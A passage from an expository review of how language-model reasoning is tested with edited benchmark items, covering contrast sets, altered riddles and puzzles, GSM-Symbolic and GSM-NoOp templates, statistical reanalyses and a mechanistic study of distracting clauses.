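A stricter method is to edit an item so that it has a definite new answer, and to require the model to get both versions right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to ten existing datasets. A contrast set is an original test item and one or more slightly edited versions, usually with different answers. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

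Because the edits in a contrast set are small, most of the original item's cues remain but now accompany a different answer. Mirrored items work similarly, but contrast sets don't try to balance every cue exactly.

Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, wrote the edits. Gardner and colleagues advise against using online workers, who may not know exactly what the dataset is meant to test. They also advise against watching a model's answers while editing, since this steers the edits towards that model's peculiarities, as happened with ANLI. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took about 17 to 50 hours. Edits to grammatical diagrams took 15 minutes each.

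The main measure is the consistency score, which gives credit for a set only if the model answers every item in it correctly, including the original:

consistency = (sets with every answer right) / (all sets)

Suppose a model answers three sets of four items, getting all four right in one set and three right in each of the others. Its accuracy is 10/12, or 83%, but its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every item right, is 1/3, or 33%. A model that never changes its answer within a set has zero consistency if every set contains an edit that changes the correct answer.

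The table shows results for five of the datasets. The models were among the best available for each task at the time, and none wrote out reasoning. The DROP scores give partial credit.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review favourable? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
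| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |

A low consistency score can look worse than it is, because larger sets give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated, its expected consistency is 64% for sets of two (0.8²) but only 33% for sets of five (0.8⁵). NLVR2 has about two edits per original, so unrelated errors would give a consistency of roughly 0.764 × 0.611², or 29%. The actual score was 30%, which adds little to the two accuracies. BoolQ has almost five edits per original, and the same calculation gives about 17%. The actual score was 59%, so the model's errors must have been concentrated in some sets.

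Contrast sets can also expose a shortcut that nobody was looking for. One of the ten tasks was to decide which word a phrase describes. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The model handled both versions correctly in only 17% of such pairs. It seems to have based its answer mainly on the words up to "with", which are the same in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set would have revealed this, because a three-word sequence like "demanded talks with" rarely appears in it twice.

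### Editing logical rules

For logic problems, a builder can work out the right answer to an edited item instead of relying on someone's judgement. In *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) generated short sets of facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In the examples below, the only fact is that Charlie is tall, and the statement is "Erin is kind".

| Version | Rule | Right answer |
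|---|---|---|
| Original | Erin is kind if Charlie is tall | True |
| "And" added | Erin is kind if Charlie is tall and round | Unknown |
| "Or" added | Erin is kind if Charlie is tall or round | True |
| Rule reversed and negated | If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall | True |

The last version is the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent to the original rule, so the correct answer stays the same even though the wording changes a lot. Adding "and round" changes the wording much less, but it changes the answer because we aren't told that Charlie is round.

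Sanyal and colleagues divided their test into equivalence sets, which rewrite rules without changing their meaning, and contrast sets like those in rows two and three. They scored models from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines precision and recall for each label. T5-Large, fine-tuned to output only a label, scored 0.99 on ordinary held-out items, 0.89 on the equivalence sets and 0.46 on the contrast sets. Three computer science graduate students scored 0.91 and 0.88 on the same two kinds of set.

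Judged by the equivalence sets alone, T5-Large would have seemed to handle these rules about as well as the students. Increasing the model's size improved scores only on the contrast sets. The largest version tested, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on the contrast sets and 0.83 on the equivalence sets.

Much of the difficulty was in identifying questions that had become unanswerable. When Sanyal and colleagues removed all "unknown" items from both training and testing, RoBERTa's score on the contrast sets rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that increase must come from having only two labels to choose from, but the model was evidently better at telling true from false than at detecting a missing fact.

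### Invented words

An edit can also remove familiar content from an item. A model that has learned from its training data that robins fly can correctly answer a logic question about robins without using the premises. Replacing robins with an invented kind of animal prevents this.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used such edits to study generics, which are generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". They tested 28 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus but no reasoning models such as o1 or o3. In one item with an invented word, the premises are that zarpies live in the ocean and that Sue is a zarpie, and the question is whether we can reasonably infer that Sue lives in the ocean. The models answered only "yes" or "no".

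Each type of inference had 20 items with real words and 20 matching items with invented ones. The proportions of "yes" answers on the two versions had an average correlation of 0.95, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken concluded that the models were responding more to logical structure than to particular words. But two sets of scores can be highly correlated even if one is consistently lower, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy was the same on both versions. A separate check on random samples of the items gave correlations of only about 0.72, even with 20 items per type of inference.

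The models did much worse when an edit should have changed their answer. If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, we can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but this doesn't follow deductively, because Chuck might be an exception. On inferences of this form, the 28 models averaged 81% when asked what we can reasonably infer and 25% when asked what follows deductively. They averaged 75% on the deductive question when the premise was changed to "All cats are cute", which makes the right answer "yes". Many models may simply have favoured "yes". Swapping in invented words can't reveal this, because the right answer stays the same.

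Asking models to write out their reasoning did not generally help on the reasonable inferences. It lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among models that scored above 75% when answering directly. Some of the written answers treated generics as if they allowed no exceptions.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more current models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They call the altered versions "riddle riddles". In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The intended answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

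Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They report that no model used extended reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a human grader's on a sample of 240. They also recruited 100 people, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper.

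The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The last column of the table shows how many of the real riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Nearly exact completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
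| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from answering as if there were a trick. The altered versions were much easier for people, so difficulty can't explain the models' drop in accuracy.

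The completion test checked for memorisation. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them. When a model's completion of a particular riddle was one standard deviation more similar to the original text, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Memory probably helped models solve the original riddles but interfered when they tried the altered ones.

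But a model can memorize a riddle without making this mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, yet Gemini scored 86% on the altered versions and Claude scored 35%.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per item, but found while grading that some items had more than one valid answer. In the cowboy riddle, for example, the cowboy might have arrived just after midnight on Sunday, slept and left that morning, and even in the altered version the horse could still be named Sunday. They accepted such answers, which raised people's accuracy on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The new scoring slightly reduced the models' estimated gap and left the main findings the same as under the original plan, which matters because changing the scoring after seeing the data can be a way to get a better result.

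The comparison with people is weakened by a difference in procedure. Each person saw both kinds of item in one session and could have noticed that some had no trick, but the models got each item in a separate conversation. Expecting a trick is also reasonable if most riddle-like questions have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but reply that the models still failed to check whether a particular question needed a trick. Their reply seems right, since an answer that leaves out the word "Monday" is wrong however common trick questions are.

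### Altered puzzles and reasoning models

Extended reasoning could help or hurt on such items. Writing more gives a model more chances to account for the changed word, but also to abandon a simple correct answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 versions of 25 well-known puzzles, each altered so that the right answer changes. The reasoning model o3 solved 60% of them, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. It solved 48 that GPT-4o failed, and failed only three that GPT-4o solved. However, the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning.

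In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several models with their reasoning mode on and off. They altered classic puzzles to make them trivial. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. The table shows accuracy on 80 such puzzles.

| Model | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
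| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so this comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning made three of the four models much worse. Misreading the question does not seem to be the main reason, because in 96% of Qwen3-32B's attempts with the longer-reasoning mode on, its early reasoning reflected the puzzle's actual conditions. On the rabbit puzzle, a reasoning model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" and then solved the familiar version, in which the rabbits multiply.

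The two studies altered similar puzzles in similar ways, so their different results probably have more to do with which models they compared. Switching a model's reasoning mode on and off gives better evidence about the effect of extended reasoning. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's result shows that longer reasoning doesn't have to cause the problem.

### How edits go wrong

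An edit can make an item harder as well as change its answer. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets shouldn't introduce new challenges, but some of their edits to DROP added steps to the problem. The model scored 79.9% on the originals, 67.5% on the items with added steps, and 47.3% on items where the edit changed the order of events, so the added steps weren't the main problem.

They also had researchers answer original and edited items from four datasets, with nobody answering items they had edited. On film reviews, the researchers' accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the edited items, and the model's by 9.6. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, the researchers' accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Nearly half the model's loss on Quoref might therefore come from the edited items being harder or less clear.

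A builder can also vary familiarity and difficulty separately. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) does this with puzzles about what people know, changing the story in some versions and making the inference more complex in others. Most models handled substantial changes to the story well but struggled when the puzzle treated its characters differently and needed several steps. If every version had combined both changes, the poor results would have looked like a failure to handle unfamiliar wording.

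Unnatural wording is another problem. Some of the models that Jang and colleagues tested took an unusual condition for a typing error. One puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model took that statement for a mistake too. People make typing errors in ordinary use, so correcting one can be helpful. Several altered riddles are similarly odd. One says that you have ten peaches, lose three and now have seven, then asks how that is possible. A person who asks this seriously probably has something more complicated in mind.

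Jang and colleagues tested how much suspicion of errors mattered by adding notes to altered competition maths problems, saying that there were no errors and that the model must follow the conditions. The most effective note raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to 43%, still far below its 73% on the original problems.

An edit can leave an item without a definite answer. Jang and colleagues had a language model write 450 variants of 90 competition problems, and only 34 passed checks by another model and a person. One rejected variant of a card problem multiplied the number of cards by −3. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. This removes only the ambiguities that the models' answers reveal, and it makes the test's wording depend on those answers.

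Expert labels don't always show whether a model's answer is wrong. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored answers against the judgements of specialists in logic, but earlier experiments had found that ordinary people sometimes draw different conclusions from the same premises. A model that disagrees with the label on such an item may have made a mistake, or may have interpreted the sentence as many people would.

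## Rewriting arithmetic word problems

Arithmetic word problems are easy to edit in bulk because a program can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. They are also central to a dispute about whether language models reason. Most of that dispute concerns GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school maths problems with 7,473 training items and 1,319 test items. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

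GSM8K is public and popular, so its test items may well be in models' training data. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without solving the problems. A model that had only learned which calculations usually go with which kinds of story might also score well.

### Turning a problem into a template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models could still solve GSM8K problems after small changes. They picked 100 test problems at random and turned each into a template with slots for names, objects and numbers. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates, which in slightly simplified form reads:

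[Name] can peel [A] [food] a minute and sauté [B] [food] in [C] minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté [D] [food]?

Peeling takes D/A minutes. There are D/B batches to sauté, and each takes C minutes, so the answer is:

D/A + (D/B) × C

The template also limits what can go in each slot. For example, A must be between 4 and 15, and D must be divisible by both A and B. If Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 120 to prepare, the answer is 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. If Claire peels 8 onions a minute, sautés 40 in 12 minutes and has 160 to prepare, the same steps give 20 + 48 = 68 minutes.

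Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem and arranged the 5,000 items into 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. They reviewed ten versions of each problem by hand and rechecked any item that fewer than two models had solved.

They tested 21 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and an instruction to think step by step. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models. The last two, o1-mini and o1-preview, are early reasoning models.

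| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
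| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered most models' accuracy by a few points, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since a model that had seen the original problems in training would have an advantage only on those.

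### Longer problems

Some versions add information that the solution needs. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The longest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes the answer $18.

Most models did worse with each added clause, and the second clause usually lowered accuracy more than the first. Mirzadeh and colleagues say this fits their view that models match patterns, because accuracy falls at an increasing rate while the number of steps grows steadily. But the longer problems are harder than the originals, so the drop doesn't measure shortcut use as a gap between matched items would. And o1-preview did about as well on the longest problems as on the originals.

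In a more informative experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from separate templates. The model improved slightly on other problems with one added clause but got worse on problems with two.

### One irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy came from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems that each include a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis whatever their size. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

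Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" comes from this result and means 65 percentage points. The best model, o1-preview, scored 15 points lower on GSM-NoOp than on the same templates without the added clause. When asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year, it calculated last year's bill instead.

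The extra clause preserves the problem's meaning and adds no calculation, so these gaps are much harder to attribute to difficulty than the gaps for longer problems. They suggest that models take the shortcut of using every number in the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that most problems in models' training data contained only the information needed to solve them, in which case this shortcut would nearly always have worked. They also noticed that models tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

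Solved examples in the prompt helped little. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to apply the same method to new numbers. The stronger models' scores hardly changed, although some weaker models did much better. In another test, the prompt contained eight different problems whose solutions each ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

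A few of the items have debatable answers. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question makes it a condition. People usually expect the details they are given to matter, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these problems.

From these results, GSM-Symbolic hypothesises that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. On this view, models can do more than memorise answers, because they can match fairly abstract patterns of steps, but this is still not formal reasoning.

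### Is the drop from new names and numbers real?

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 test sets differed by more than 12 points, although every set contained the same 100 problems with different details. As part of their argument, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the scores of a grade-school student who understood the maths would not vary this much.

However, chance alone could produce this much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. A 12-point range across 50 sets would then not be unusual. Gemma's standard deviation was about 3 points.

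Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made a detailed statistical case against Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner either can solve a problem or can't, rather than having an 80% chance of solving it, and that changing a name in the problem should make no difference. Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved a problem but failed a version with different names.

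They have a point. All the models except the two o1 models always chose the most probable next word, so the same prompt should have produced the same answer every time, and any change in the answer must have come from the new name. That is a failure under the working definition of reasoning for these tests. But it may be an occasional slip, which would not show that the model generally solves problems by matching patterns.

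Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 21 open models on the originals and their variants, using the same prompt. They point out that the 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. A model that can't handle one template will probably fail most of its 50 versions. To allow for this, they used a mixed model, which estimates an overall effect while letting groups of items differ. In statisticians' shorthand it is:

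Correct ~ Variant + (1 | template)

The left side is whether the language model got an item right. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and the last term gives each template its own level of difficulty. Written out, the mixed model is:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + b × Variant + u

Here p is the probability of a right answer, a is the baseline, and u is the adjustment for the template. If b is negative, the language model does worse on variants than on originals made from the same templates. Długosz and colleagues fitted this equation separately for each language model. To see how much b depended on the particular templates, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of templates.

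The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models, but after correcting for the number of tests, it was significant only for Phi-2, which fell from 60% to 40%.

The other 19 models may also have been affected, because with only 100 originals for comparison, this method could easily miss a drop of five points. Of all 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. But the models all answered the same 100 originals, so if those problems happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

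The reanalysis also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Gemma 7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions both scored 25.6% on the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. When Długosz and colleagues reran Gemma 7B, it scored 47.7% on the variants, and its apparent drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. The largest disagreements between the two studies involve repeated figures like these, so copying errors seem likely.

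### Larger numbers and different prompts

The variants contain larger numbers, which makes them harder in at least one respect. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the distributions of numbers in the original problems and the variants and found a clear difference. The share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points.

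They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum covers every whole number written in digits. For Sophia's shrimps it is log 6 + log 30 + log 10 + log 120, or about 5.3, and for Claire's onions it is about 5.8. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed model for the eight language models with a significant drop, the drop was no longer significant for four of them.

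For some of these four models, that may reflect the significance threshold more than the numbers in the problems. Gemma 2B's odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.42 times its odds on an original. With γ in the statistical model, the ratio was 0.49, which is hardly different. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers probably explain a good part of that model's drop.

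Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic was not the problem, because Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K problems and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations, at these rates 4.3% of the solutions to the originals and 6.6% of the solutions to the variants would contain an arithmetic mistake. That difference alone would lower accuracy on the variants by about two points.

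Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts with the same eight models. Two reworded the solved examples, one of them using headings for what is given and what to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran so that the model did not have to do the arithmetic itself. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of these prompts. Phi-2 still showed a drop when it wrote its solutions in words but not when it wrote programs, which suggests that it struggled mainly with arithmetic.

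Other results are less clear. When Llama 3 8B had to write its solution under headings, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 16%, and it often gave no answer. A model that fails most of the originals has little accuracy left to lose on the variants. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

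Some versions may be much harder than others, even though the average drop is small. Mondorf and colleagues searched for versions that were hard for Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models, which wrote out their steps but are not reasoning models. They measured how much a model's internal activations during a solution differed from those during its correct solutions to other versions of the same problem. They then changed one slot at a time and kept the versions with the largest difference. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these versions as on randomly chosen ones.

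Searching for failures is useful to someone who needs a model to be reliable on every version of a problem, but it can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Some of the hard versions may also be hard only because their arithmetic is harder, since many of the moderately unusual solutions contained only small arithmetic errors.

### A neutral clause as a control

Długosz and colleagues did not test irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not apply to the largest drops. However, an irrelevant clause makes a problem longer and usually adds a number, and either change could confuse a model even if the model did not mistake the clause for part of the problem.

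Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these possibilities in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. GSM-NoOp is not public, so they made their own version. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three irrelevant clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that was tempting but did not affect the answer. They also wrote a neutral filler clause of the same length with the same digits. In the kiwi problem, this filler could mention that Oliver's basket has a 5 painted on it. A second filler had no digits.

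The table shows accuracy for two of their three models, neither of which is a reasoning model. The last row is for the version by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which the added clause requires an extra calculation.

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B, steps | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Gemma 2 9B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 24.1% | 85.9% |
| Filler without digits | 94.1% | 23.7% | 85.6% |
| Filler with digits | 89.8% | 17.4% | 78.3% |
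| Irrelevant but tempting | 78.0% | 14.0% | 55.6% |
| Needed for the answer | 91.2% | 6.8% | 76.1% |

When Llama wrote out its steps, extra length lowered its score by about one point. Adding a stray number lowered it by about four more, and making the clause sound relevant lowered it by another twelve. Neutral filler with digits therefore accounts for less than a third of the total drop, and the rest comes from the clause seeming relevant.

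The last row shows that Llama lost only about 4 points when a new clause required an extra calculation. It lost 17 when the new clause was tempting but required no calculation. If length were the main difficulty, we would expect the opposite. The third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern, losing 4 points with the needed clause and about 16 with the tempting one.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

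Qu and Gomes then looked inside the models for the point at which the irrelevant clause causes errors. They divided solving a word problem into four stages, illustrated here with a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each.

1. Schema abstraction: set aside the ducks and muffins and keep the relationships between the quantities.
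2. Operation planning: choose the operations, here two subtractions and a multiplication.
3. Operand binding: put in the numbers, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. Computation: work out the answer, $18.

Llama 3.3 70B processes text in a series of 80 layers. Qu and Gomes looked for layers where changes in the model's activations matched these stages. At layer 22, for example, they could no longer recover story words such as "ducks" from the activations at the point just before the answer. At layer 40, the numbers from the problem appeared there.

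To find the planning stage, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They paired problems that differed by one necessary operation and replaced the activations for one question with those for the other. In the early layers, this made the model treat the first problem like the second. By layer 36, the replacement had little effect, so the model had apparently chosen its operations by then.

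They applied the same method to 346 pairs in which Llama solved the problem with a neutral filler but failed when the filler was replaced by a tempting but irrelevant clause. As Llama processed the version with the tempting clause, they replaced its activations for the question with those from the filler version. This fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but by layer 36 it recovered only a tenth of the loss. The clause therefore caused the error between those layers, where the model plans its operations.

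Within these layers, Qu and Gomes picked out 297 attention heads (components that move information between words) that carried information from the irrelevant clause and so made the model more or less likely to use it. When they switched off all 297, Llama solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right. When they switched off the same number of heads in other layers, it still solved 98%. In a sample of the new failures, 91% came from choosing the wrong operations, compared with 10% of the failures caused by switching off other heads.

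Doubling the output of the 134 heads that worked against using the clause also fixed 51% of the original mistakes, while doubling the output of a similar number of heads in other layers fixed 19%. But doubling the output of the heads that worked in favour of using the clause fixed 33%, so the two groups don't have neatly opposite roles.

Qu and Gomes conclude that a distracting clause corrupts the planning stage, not the model's reasoning as a whole. Their evidence about where the failure occurs is good, and they found the failure at the same stage in Gemma and Qwen. But this evidence does not rule out a shortcut, because a model that tends to use every number would also go wrong in planning, when it decides what to do with the numbers.

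### New problems and new methods

Templates keep the original story and method, so a model that has memorised a problem may still have an advantage on its variants. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues avoided this with GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and complexity. If a model does better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, it has probably benefited from seeing GSM8K or close copies. The comparison assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which outsiders can't easily check because Zhang and colleagues did not release GSM1k's problems.

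A model could also have learned a method so thoroughly that it applies the method where it doesn't work. MATH-Perturb (2025) tests for this with simple and hard edits to competition problems. The hard edits make the original method fail. In a much easier example, dividing a tank's volume by the flow rate gives the time it takes to fill, but not if the flow doubles every minute. Like the altered puzzles that reasoning models turned back into familiar ones, such an edit can catch a model solving the familiar problem instead of the one it was given, but it can also make the problem harder.

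### Graded changes

Most of these studies make each kind of change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the same 100 problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues but makes each kind of change at up to five levels. The changes include rewording, typing errors, irrelevant sentences, padding and contradictory instructions. Other language models generated and checked the items, and 4,473 of the 5,673 passed.

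Golsefid's main score gives more weight to items whose text changed more:

stability = Σ (correct × change) / Σ change

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "change" is the share of the text that differs from the original. Suppose a model solves a problem after a 10% change and fails another after a 40% change. Its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

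The table shows ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems and stability on three kinds of changed ones. Golsefid describes one of the four models, o4-mini, as oriented towards reasoning. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps.

| Model | Unchanged | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Contradictory instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 74.0% |
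| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini in Golsefid's test, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues found a 15-point drop for o1-preview on GSM-NoOp. GPT-4o-mini, which was in both studies, fell by about 38 points on GSM-NoOp and by 21 on Golsefid's test. The scoring and prompts differ, but Golsefid's irrelevant sentences were probably less misleading, so o4-mini might still lose some accuracy on GSM-NoOp.

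The drop in accuracy on items with contradictory instructions is hard to interpret. These items keep the original problem but add text such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a command to disregard part of the task. A model that obeys may be doing what the user appears to want, so its wrong answer is little evidence of whether it can do the maths.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. The models recognised this 92–95% of the time when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini recognised it only 7–8% of the time and usually calculated a number anyway. Phi-4-mini recognised it 47% of the time despite being the weakest at ordinary problems, so being better at arithmetic evidently did not make the models more likely to detect an impossible premise.

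### The newest models

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a different kind of edit. The researchers had language models rewrite each problem's story while keeping its numbers, calculation and answer. For example, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a spreading rumour. Two people then checked every rewritten problem. Singh and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K and also to GSM-Symbolic, whose problems already had new names and numbers.

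The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with GSM8K. It also gives the reasoning setting for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which can reason for longer or shorter periods.

| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −1.7 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
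| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −2.2 | −4.7 | −11.3 |

Changing only the names and numbers now makes very little difference, but every model still does worse when the story changes too. More reasoning slightly reduces GPT-5's drops in score. On a third set, which combines new stories with a wider range of earlier edits, medium reasoning reduced its drop from 12.9 points to 9.1.

Part of this gap comes from how Singh and colleagues chose the problems. They gave the rewritten problems to three other models and dropped any that all three solved, unless the wording was moderately similar to the original. This removed many easy problems. Under the strictest version of the filter, which removed every problem that all three models solved, the tested models lost an average of about 28% of their accuracy on the sets that combined new stories with earlier edits. As with the filtered NLI datasets, the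 gap depends too much on the filter to show how often models fail on an ordinary rewritten problem.

GPT-5.1 is the newest model these studies tested, and developers have since released stronger ones. For reasoning models up to GPT-5.1, the evidence suggests that changing names and numbers lowers accuracy by a point or two, and that rewriting the story lowers it more, though the filtering makes it uncertain how much more. We don't yet know whether tempting irrelevant clauses still mislead the strongest models of 2026. Testing those models on the clauses and neutral fillers that Qu and Gomes wrote would be a good way to find out.

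## Holding out types of reasoning

A model that solves every rewritten version of a word problem may still know only a fixed set of methods. To test for this, a builder can hold out a type of reasoning that follows from the same rules as the types the model has practised. A model that has learned the rules should handle the held-out type as well as the practised ones.

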